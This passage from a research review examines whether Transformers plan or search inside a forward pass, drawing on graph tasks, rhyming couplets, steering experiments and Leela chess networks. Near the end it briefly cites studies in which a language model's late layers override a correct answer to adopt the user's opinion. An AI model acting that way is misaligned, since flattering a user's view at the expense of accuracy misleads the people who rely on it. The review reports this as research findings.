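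Frydenlund also questions whether the task tests planning at all. In one experiment, the models first had to list the arms by pairing each first node with its last. They learned to name the first nodes in order but could not match them to the right last nodes, even though matching them requires no choice between arms. The hard part seems to be following an arm through a shuffled list of edges. None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as graphs grew, and the largest graphs tested had only five arms of 15 nodes.

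### Can training produce a general search?

Saparov and colleagues had already found that performance depends heavily on the training examples. They gave small Transformers random graphs and asked for the next node on a path to a goal. Most random graphs need only one or two steps of look-ahead, and a model trained on them did badly on graphs that needed more. A model trained on graphs with every amount of look-ahead up to 20 steps equally common was nearly perfect. It had learned to join pieces of path, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. A model trained on up to 12 steps could solve graphs that needed 13 or 14 steps but no more, perhaps because its training had never required joining the longest pieces available.

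As the graphs got larger, though, fewer training runs succeeded. Neither making the models bigger nor letting them write out a depth-first search helped consistently. Depth-first search follows one branch until it fails, then backs up to try another. Writing it out needed only three layers, but the models still struggled on larger graphs. These were very small networks, so it's hard to say what the results imply for large ones.

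Ma and Sojoudi are more optimistic about written search. They prove that two layers can carry out a depth-first search when the model writes each move, whereas a single layer would have to be far wider. They also prove that training can find the two-layer solution and that this solution works on new graphs. But the proof about training covers an idealised form of training on carefully chosen examples, which may be why the failures that Saparov and colleagues saw don't appear.

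### What do large models solve without written reasoning?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested much larger models on star graphs. The models had to name the first node of the correct arm immediately, and each training run used arms of only one length, so a model could not build up from easier cases. A small Transformer trained from scratch learned arms of up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are far larger, learned arms of up to five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached seven with hidden reasoning switched off and some solved examples in its prompt. These figures are generous, since an arm length counted as solved if a model did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

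The larger models could handle longer arms than they could learn from directly. Models fine-tuned on arms of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but the best models fine-tuned on shorter arms could handle up to eight steps. They had learned a procedure from easier examples and could run it for a few more steps. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the path backwards, the models needed only 20 training updates to handle arms of 20 steps. Writing out the path gave the models both more computation and feedback on every step, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

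Results are similar for questions that combine facts. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no CoT) reasoning* (2026) uses questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. To answer immediately, a model has to retrieve the age in its earlier layers and use it to find the element in later ones. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Both models are now about a year old or older, so these scores are not the limits of current systems, but they are much higher than most earlier work would have suggested.

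Models usually fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes experiments in which models could recall two facts separately but could not combine them. In some cases the intermediate fact was present inside the network, but the later layers did not use it. One possible explanation is that the second fact is stored in layers that come too early to use the result of the first.

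How a model learned the facts also matters. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which ruled out remembered answers. The models could not combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test that needs no stored facts. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks when one of those others was born. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing among the three years, though a one-step version was almost trivial for them. Larger models trained on far more text can evidently do better, so this ability may develop late in training.

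Some models have given better immediate answers to mathematics problems when the prompt included filler after the problem, such as counting up from 1. The filler contains no working and can't add sequential steps to a forward pass. It gives every layer more positions to compute in, so the gain may come from extra parallel computation. But the prompt also included a statement that the filler was there to give the models more room, and that wording alone could have improved the answers.

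### Which of these limits comes from coupling?

These cases involve limits on what a network can represent, on what training finds, and on how much computation the model gets. Training is the limit in the path-star task. Frydenlund's small networks solve it after slightly different training, so they can represent a solution and have enough layers to run it. The worst cases of satisfiability need more computation than any efficient method uses. Repeated squaring needs more sequential steps than a forward pass has, so a network of fixed depth can't represent a solution. Writing out the steps removes this limit. Two-step questions are harder to classify. The models have dozens of layers and have learned the facts, which suggests that training is the limit, but writing down the intermediate fact also gives a model more computation, so computation may also be a limit.

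None of this requires separate components for search, evaluation and output. Combining them matters when an answer is easy to check but the model cannot use the check. Bachmann and Nagarajan's own test suggests that a program wrapped around their models could recover a plan from them, although they write that none could. The models followed almost any arm correctly once they had its first node. A simple program could start them on each arm in turn and keep the path that ended at the goal, which would take at most five tries on a graph with five arms. Separating search from output would therefore fix the answers, even though training caused the failure. With a hard formula of 300 variables, trying every assignment could take $2^{300}$ attempts, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so even a perfect checker is of little use unless something else narrows the candidates.

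## Do language models plan ahead inside a forward pass?

A model that answers directly commits to its first token before writing the rest. How much harm this does depends on what the network has already computed about the rest of the answer. If it has already selected an ending and chooses its first words to fit, writing from left to right does less harm than critics such as LeCun suggest.

Much of the evidence comes from rhyming couplets. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and make sense. A model could choose that word only when it gets there, or choose it before starting the line and write towards it.

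### Why decoding a future word is not enough

One way to look for a plan is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict a word the model will write several tokens later. Several studies have taken a successful probe as evidence of planning, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe can succeed without any planning. They give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which has no need to plan even though a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead. Probes can also pick up information that a model contains but never uses.

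Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by what an internal representation causes. Suppose a model represents a word $t$ at least two tokens before writing it. In forward planning, this representation causes the model to write $t$. In backward planning, it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for $t$. They count a model as planning only if it does both.

When a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin, and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This is forward planning without backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital's name. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" is right only because "accountant" begins with a vowel. If the representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an", this is both forward and backward planning.

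To test whether a model plans ahead, researchers have to change its activations and see what it then writes. Steering strengthens or weakens a representation, while activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run.

### Rabbits and habits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

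To find out where "rabbit" came from, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to approximate the model's calculations using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. They then traced which features had contributed to the last word. An important part of the work took place at the line break, before the second line began, where features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to combine the required sound with the topic when it reached the end of the line.

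The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. They helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about clouds and rain, for example, injecting "green" produced "And all the world is wet and green".

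Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, at least in some poems. But the 70% figure shows that the model can follow a plan it is given, and is little help in estimating how often it makes one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have had no plan, or their 30 million features may have missed it. Their evidence about where the plan is located comes from a single poem, in which steering away from "rabbit" and "habit" and towards "green" had an effect only at the line-break token.

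### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for simpler plans in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, whose public weights let anyone repeat the work. The main task used sentences like the one about the accountant. All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well with "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a".

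The smaller models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a similar task, the models read that there were five dogs and that four had left, and had to continue with "Now there is 1". Those with fewer than 14 billion parameters got the number right but still produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word inside the models. Setting these features to zero made models fail in some cases where they had correctly used "an". Multiplying them by five in cases that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Results for sentences that needed "a" hardly changed, probably because "a" is the default and a model can get it right without a plan.

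The "accountant" feature might instead make "an" more likely directly, because the two words often occur together, without the model working back from the goal. But when Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features again while freezing all the others, the effect became much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, such as ones that promote "a" or "an" as the next word. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the model also seemed to plan. A Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", worked less well.

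Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of the same ability in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method that needs no second network. To steer a model from the answer "eye" to the answer "heart", for instance, they computed

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{heart}} - \bar{x}_{\text{eye}})$$

where $\bar{x}_{\text{heart}}$ is the average activation at one position, such as the question mark, over many questions whose answer is "heart". They then added $s$ at that position in a question about an eye. The models became more likely to answer "heart" and also more likely to write "a" before it. Maar and colleagues saw this in all 23 models.

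Maar and colleagues pushed a model towards an answer and looked for any shift in its choice of article ("a" or "an"), whereas Hanna and Ameisen measured how often a model chose the right article without being pushed. In a small model, the answer may well influence the article, but too weakly to overcome the model's tendency to write "a".

### How far ahead do models plan in a couplet?

A plan for a rhyme has to last a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines to complete, and the largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When they traced how the larger models did it, they found little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line, and the model then picked a matching word.

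Hanna and Ameisen tested this by steering the models, weakening the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took lines the models had written with and without steering and removed the last word from each. If the steered lines had been written to lead up to the new rhyme, a model steered towards that rhyme should have produced it more often after those lines than after the unsteered ones. It was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either.

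Maar and colleagues got a more positive result from a different test. They took the second line of a couplet, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed both its last word and the whole first line. The model then had to finish the line without any sign that a rhyme was due. All 23 models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have made certain endings more likely. Lines written under steering raised the odds of the new rhyme to a similar degree.

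These findings may conflict less than they appear to. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B from the rhyme "-ick" to "-ain", a line about enduring every trick became one about enduring "sun and rain". Almost anyone would finish "sun and" with "rain", so the line passes their test even though only its last few words changed. They traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between positions. Copying only these heads' steered activations into an unsteered run recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect in four examples, and the heads mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in their largest model that prepared for a specific word slightly ahead, such as one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". Open models of this size probably plan short phrases more often than whole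 lines.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training does little to reward planning further ahead. Under teacher forcing, which Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed for the path-star failures, a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct text to continue from. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output does make it continue from its mistakes, so it may reward planning more. If so, how far a model plans depends at least partly on its training, even though it always writes one token at a time.

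### Does the model use what it stores at the line break?

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of Maar and colleagues' models, but it is weak evidence of a plan. A model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would also have to use that word, so changing the word's representation is rather like changing the prompt. Steering at the line break is more informative, because a line break has no sound and the network must have put any rhyme information there.

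Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether the rhyme is present at the line break and whether the model uses it in *Where's the Plan?*. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes looking eight tokens ahead did far better in couplets than in ordinary text, where they did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested also gave clearly better predictions at the line break than at the first word of the new line, which suggests that the line break has a special role.

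For the second check, Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts whose first lines ended differently, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They ran the "fear" prompt, copied the model's activation at the line break into a run of the "fright" prompt, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, it did so up to 63% of the time (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts.

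In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, but patching the line break did not. After about layer 30 of 62, only patching the line break did. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the word to the line break. When they changed only what those heads carried, 57% of the lines took the new rhyme.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer, although a probe could read the rhyme there. These models still relied on the rhyme word itself, which shows that a successful probe does not establish that a model has a plan. Size alone can't explain why they differed from the Gemma model, since the Llama model is much larger. Maar and colleagues likewise found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

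Attempts to repeat the Claude result at the line break have failed in very small models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported that steering worked at a single position in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, as it had in Claude. A correction in July explained that this position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. Steering there cannot test for planning, because the model is about to write the word anyway.

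In *Planning or Improvisation?*, from September, Jacopin (2026) had the small models write a whole line. The prompt ended at the line break, where Jacopin steered the model towards a chosen word. In Gemma 2 2B, steering towards "around" made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but didn't change the rhyme. In a typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", the last word comes six tokens after "Around" and still rhymes with the "about" in the prompt.

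The features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer at once, with the one from a poem with a different rhyme. Ma and Rui ran a similar all-layer test on their models. The table's first row gives the share of lines that ended in the injected word, and the other rows give the share that took the new rhyme.

| Model | Intervention at the line break | Lines with the new ending |
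|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a chosen word injected | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Activation replaced in every layer | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Activation replaced in every layer | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Activation replaced in every layer | 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Activation replaced in every layer | 0.9% |

The figure for Gemma 2 2B is 11 lines out of 1,260, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could easily produce. Jacopin thinks this limits where the Claude result applies but doesn't refute it, which seems right given how much smaller the models are. Evidently only some models learn to store a rhyme at the line break, and a model can rhyme quite well without doing so. Current frontier models are much more capable than any of these, so they may plan further ahead.

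### Is latent planning a form of search?

Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", active at the same time, but a search would also have to compare the lines that would lead to each. The model may instead have used a heuristic, in which the sound of the first line activates both words, the mention of a carrot strengthens one of them, and the model picks the word with the stronger activation.

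*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) gives broader evidence that models hold alternatives. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes, then measured how much information one code carries about another, using artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text. The models retained information about correct continuations that they did not go on to write, to a degree that varied with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model. As with probes, this shows that the information is there, but the model may never use it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the measure only to compare cases, not as a direct measure of planning.

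The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger has given a reason to doubt that training would produce a real comparison of candidates at a single token position. Each layer applies its weights there once, to one list of numbers, so a circuit that works out how good one candidate is can't also evaluate a second. To evaluate five candidates in parallel, the network needs five copies of the circuit in its weights, and training has to build every one. Evaluating them one after another takes just as many copies, because each later layer has its own weights.

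A Transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it can use the same circuit to evaluate candidates at different positions. If the prompt lists five options, the network can evaluate each one where it appears and compare the results afterwards. Path-finding tasks allow this because the prompt lists every edge of the graph. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that look-ahead is possible for graphs therefore does not show that a model could compare answers it has to generate itself.

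Roger's argument concerns what training is likely to find, and it has less force when the evaluation is simple. A language model's last step can score every token in its vocabulary at once because each token has its own row of weights. Qwen3-32B has 151,936 rows of 5,120 weights, or about 778 million weights, by Ma and Rui's figures, and each row computes only a weighted sum. Scoring "rabbit" above "habit" may need little more than a weighted sum. Checking whether 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes a much larger circuit, and a network would need a separate copy of it for each pair of factors it checked in parallel.

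### Mallen's best-of-a-list experiment

Alex Mallen, who had discussed the question with Roger, tried a simple behavioural test in 2024 and described it in *A quick experiment on LMs' inductive biases in performing search*. The models had to pick the best item from a list such as

A. (2, [3, 2, 1])

B. (0, [2, 1, 3])

C. (1, [2, 3, 1])

The first number gives the position of a digit in the brackets, counting from 0. Item A is therefore worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth 3, so the answer is C. A model has to work out each item's value and then choose the highest.

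Mallen gave the model the task in three ways. In the first, the model could explain its working before answering. In the second, the instructions came before the list and the model had to reply with a single letter, so it could work out each item's value at that item's position as it read the list. In the third, the list came before the instructions. The model could hardly have worked out the values before it read the instructions, so it had to do everything in the few tokens that remained.

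GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did best when they wrote out their working. When they had to answer with just a letter, GPT-4-turbo sometimes succeeded, but only when the instructions came first. GPT-3.5-turbo failed with either order. A commenter on the post found a similar effect when GPT-3.5-turbo had to apply a rule for rearranging items several times. It did better when the instructions came before the rule.

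This fits Roger's argument, but the experiment can't show whether the difficulty lies in evaluating the items or comparing them. Mallen also gave the models a single item and asked for its value. GPT-4-turbo did nearly as badly on this when the instructions came last, so it may have failed on the list because it could not work out the values. Oddly, GPT-3.5-turbo did better than GPT-4-turbo on this simpler task. Mallen ran the experiment in a day with lightly tuned prompts, and suggested repeating it with a value that models can compute from memory.

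Nobody seems to have rerun the experiment on newer models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. More recent models can make some use of spare token positions, such as those added by filler text. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain from filler did not depend on how the prompt described the filler's purpose, so the wording alone does not explain the gain. A model could in principle evaluate a different candidate at each spare position, but nobody has shown that this causes the gain.

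### What would show a real comparison?

Models that keep computing in internal vectors before they write do something closer to search. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that read that starfish are not fish and then had to say what they are. It first gave several answers roughly equal weight, then settled on "fish", then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". If such a model runs the same layers repeatedly, it can use the same circuit to evaluate many candidates, so Roger's argument no longer applies.

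None of these experiments shows an ordinary language model comparing complete alternatives within one forward pass. To show that, researchers would have to find at least two whole continuations represented at the same time, each with its own evaluation. They would then have to change one evaluation without changing the continuations, and see the model choose differently. Finding that a model follows a single line ahead, as some chess networks do, would not be enough. Lindsey and colleagues came closest when they suppressed "rabbit" and the model wrote "habit" instead, but they removed a candidate rather than changing the model's evaluation of one.

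## In chess networks, do learned habits override look-ahead?

Chess networks allow tests that are hard to run on language models. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network normally guides a tree search, but it can also choose a move without search, in one forward pass, by playing the move its policy output rates most probable. A conventional chess engine can check whether the move was right. As in AlphaZero, the policy output shares its layers with a value output. Leela has 15 of these shared layers, and its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Researchers can therefore test whether a network that picks a bad move also rates the resulting position as bad.

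Chess networks play surprisingly well without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a Transformer on evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish so that it could play without any search of its own. This is amortised optimisation, since Stockfish had done the searching in advance. The network arguably approached grandmaster level, at least in fast games. Extra time on the clock helps human players but not a network that makes one pass per move. In response, Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) tested Leela's networks in a similar way on 1,000 puzzles from Lichess. The Leela network that most later research has used was at least as strong as DeepMind's.

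### Does the network look ahead?

A strong move could come from look-ahead or from many learned heuristics, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight. To find out which, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's later move should affect whether the network moves the knight to g6.

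Leela's network is a Transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so Jenner and colleagues could look for this information on h4. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that changed Leela's output a lot and the weaker network's very little. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's next piece would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's target, the largest effect from patching any other square averaged 0.55.

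Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that carries information from the later square back to the first move's target. When they set the one number in this head that links the two squares to zero, the log-odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 numbers together had much less effect. Other heads connect squares that a rook, bishop or knight could move between, and the network seems to use them to work out what a piece would do after its next move. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the later square, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

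A probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the player's next piece would land, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The rhyming experiments showed that a probe is weak evidence by itself, but here its result agrees with the interventions.

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network searches, meaning that it compares that line with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 positions in which the network was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Disturbing the square of the player's second move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. The network therefore represents both lines, and what it has computed about each affects its choice.

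This is closer to a comparison than anything researchers have found in an ordinary language model, but it isn't quite one. The policy output turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering one move's score makes every other move more probable, even if the network scores each line separately and never compares them. Cruz's patching also changed the content of a line, whereas a clean test would change only its evaluation.

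Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move, though they were weak by then. The same layer-12 head handled several of these later moves, which suggests a reusable procedure. But the head responded strongly to some patterns of captures and hardly at all to others, and Cruz acknowledges that the results could reflect sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then forgets

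Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong and found that the right move can often be read from its middle layers. To read a move from a middle layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed what remained to the policy output. They then ran games between the layers. Layer 5's moves earned an Elo rating (a measure of chess strength) of 993, and layer 11's earned 1,117. The last three layers added more than 1,100 points, for a full-network rating of 2,268.

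A forgotten puzzle is one in which the correct move ranks first at some middle layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network favoured the rest of the winning line after the first move was played. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the winning lines in the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

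In one forgotten puzzle, White can sacrifice a rook on g7 and win the black queen. The network moves its king instead, which loses. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Move | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook sacrifice (wins) | 83% | 81% | 51% | 32% |
| King move (loses) | 0.3% | 6% | 30% | 53% |

The correct move might sometimes come first by luck, because there are so many layers to read from. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got much the same pattern, so the look-ahead was still working in most of them. Patching the later square had a clear effect in 86% of the puzzles they tested this way, and a probe predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

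It is less certain that look-ahead produced the right move in the first place. In 2,068 of these puzzles, look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the link in the layer-12 head displaced it from first place in 30% of these cases. Cutting both that link and a similar one in another head displaced it in 44%, compared with 7.5% for a control. These figures are minimums, because the information can take other routes. Still, heuristics that happened to suit the position may have found some of the solutions.

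### Can a habit of safe play explain the errors?

The right move in a forgotten puzzle is usually a bold one. A sacrifice occurs in 87% of the winning lines, while in 68% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. To see whether the layers differ in how cautious they are, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written formulas with which an old version of Stockfish scored features of a position, such as the safety of the king. If a move $m$ changes one of these scores by $\Delta c_m$, and layer $\ell$ gives the move a probability of $\pi_\ell(m)$, then the layer's preference for that feature is

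$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

On average across 10,000 positions from games between computers, early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. The last few layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, they found the direction in layer 13's activations that strengthens the preference for reducing threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the network had failed all of these puzzles and a change could only help. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. Pushes in random directions had much less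 effect.

With the push, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push does more than recover moves the network had already found. Puzzles reward bold play, so a network that plays more boldly will solve more of them for that reason alone. But Sandmann and colleagues found that steering against threats worked better than its link with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict. Their evidence that caution causes many of the errors is good, though they have not worked out how the network implements that caution.

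### A missed checkmate

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, but gave 35.8% to a capture by a White pawn.

Lin and colleagues approximated the network's layers with features they could interpret and switch off, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Claude. The network had computed the facts that make the queen's move checkmate. Some features represented a white bishop covering h7, and another marked the squares that a black rook defended, which did not include h7. When they falsely marked h7 as defended, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

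The problem came from White's own pawn on g2, which protects the queen but plays no part in the checkmate. Switching off the feature that represents this pawn raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overvalued its defences. Their explanation of how the pawn caused the error is less convincing. They suggest that without the pawn the network treats the queen as unprotected and so favours moving it, but directly changing the feature for whether the queen is protected raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points. They also traced this error in only one position.

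Their broader measurements help answer the question Cruz left open. For each of the two moves the network rated most probable in a position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the distinct features on them. The overlap was 1.6% when one move was clearly more probable and 8.4% when the two were close. Features on the same list also affected each other far more than they affected features on the other list. The network seems to process candidate moves in parallel and bring them together mainly at the end, when it turns their scores into probabilities.

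### Would a separate evaluation catch the error?

In the puzzle with the rook sacrifice, the value output gives White a 99.5% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.9% after the king move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that used the same network to compare those two positions would usually catch the error.

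The 97% figure does not isolate the effect of having one component propose answers and another evaluate them, which LeCun calls for. The network already has a separate value output, which is no better than the policy on the original position. In forgotten puzzles, it estimates an average chance of winning of only 21.6%, and a higher chance of losing. Once the correct move is on the board, its estimate of the chance of winning rises to 75.6%. The improvement comes from making the move and running the network again, which provides more computation and an easier position to judge.

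It also compares only two moves, one of which the researchers already knew to be right. A program without that knowledge would have to evaluate other moves too, and might rate a wrong one above the right one.

This problem affects Leela's tree search because the search starts without the answer. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on search size. They also ran a version that took its move suggestions from layer 13 instead of the final layer. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which each version played the correct first move.

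| Search limit, in positions | Suggestions from the final layer | Suggestions from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 44% |
| 8 | 54% | 75% |
| 32 | 78% | 86% |
| 128 | 92% | 95% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search corrected nearly all the errors and almost never replaced a correct move with a wrong one. The final layer's mistakes still slowed the correction, because search explores moves less when the policy rates them as unlikely.

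These experiments also help rule out the training objective as the cause. Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns to imitate a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, 93% of its visits went to the correct move on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned from the right answer. They probably never did, so the network applies a habit that works well in more ordinary positions.

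Removing the last layer, where much of the forgetting happens, isn't a simple fix for that habit, because the layer also raises the network's rating from 1,670 to 2,268. By the usual Elo formula, the full network would score about 97% in games against its own second-last layer. Part of this gap may arise because the policy output was trained to read only the last layer. But the last layer also does more good than harm on puzzles. Across the forgotten and solved puzzles combined, the full network gets the first move right in 73%, compared with 68% for layer 13.

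The error comes from a learned habit that is usually right but, in unusual positions, outweighs a better move the network has already found. Steering against the habit corrects many of these errors within a single pass, without any separate evaluation, so coupling is not their source. Coupling does leave them uncaught, because the network outputs the move without first examining the position it leads to.

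Forgotten puzzles also make the network harder to understand. Knowing about the working look-ahead mechanism that Jenner and colleagues identified isn't enough to predict whether the network will play the moves this mechanism finds. That depends on habits elsewhere in the network, which researchers have to find separately.

### How far can Leela stand in for a language model?

Leela's network and a language model are both Transformers trained to give high probability to the right output, so both can learn habits that are right on average but wrong in rare cases. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies in which a language model's late layers overrode a correct answer that could be read from its middle layers. In one, the prompt contained examples with false answers, and in the other, the model adopted the user's opinion. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network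 they checked, but these networks all have similar designs.

Chess probably favours look-ahead. The rules supply a complete list of legal moves, and the board has a place for each of them, so Roger's objection that each candidate needs a separate circuit is much weaker here. A language model answering an open question has to come up with the candidates itself. Leela also learns from the results of searches, whereas a language model learns first from human text, which rarely records the alternatives the writer rejected. Jenner and colleagues say their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

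Language models have an advantage of their own, because they can write down a step and read it again, which is like making a move and looking at the new position. But Sandmann and colleagues argue that a bad habit could be harder to correct in a model trained to reason in writing. Leela's search can promote a move that the policy rated improbable if it finds that the move leads to a good position. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning typically samples several complete chains of thought and rewards those that end in a correct answer. If a habit keeps the model from ever writing the right chain, training can't reward that chain and the habit stays. Sandmann and colleagues have not tested this on a language model.

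## Does a model know when its own answer is wrong?

Leela's value output usually favoured the right move once the network evaluated the position which that move produced. A language model can similarly evaluate its own answer if someone puts the answer into a new query and asks whether it is correct. This can reveal an error only if the model has relevant information that it failed to use when answering.

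### Measuring the gap between answering and judging

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that this gap has more than one source. Checking a solution to a hard logical formula takes far less computation than finding one. Naming the capital of France doesn't require that kind of computation, and the gap there is like the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list.

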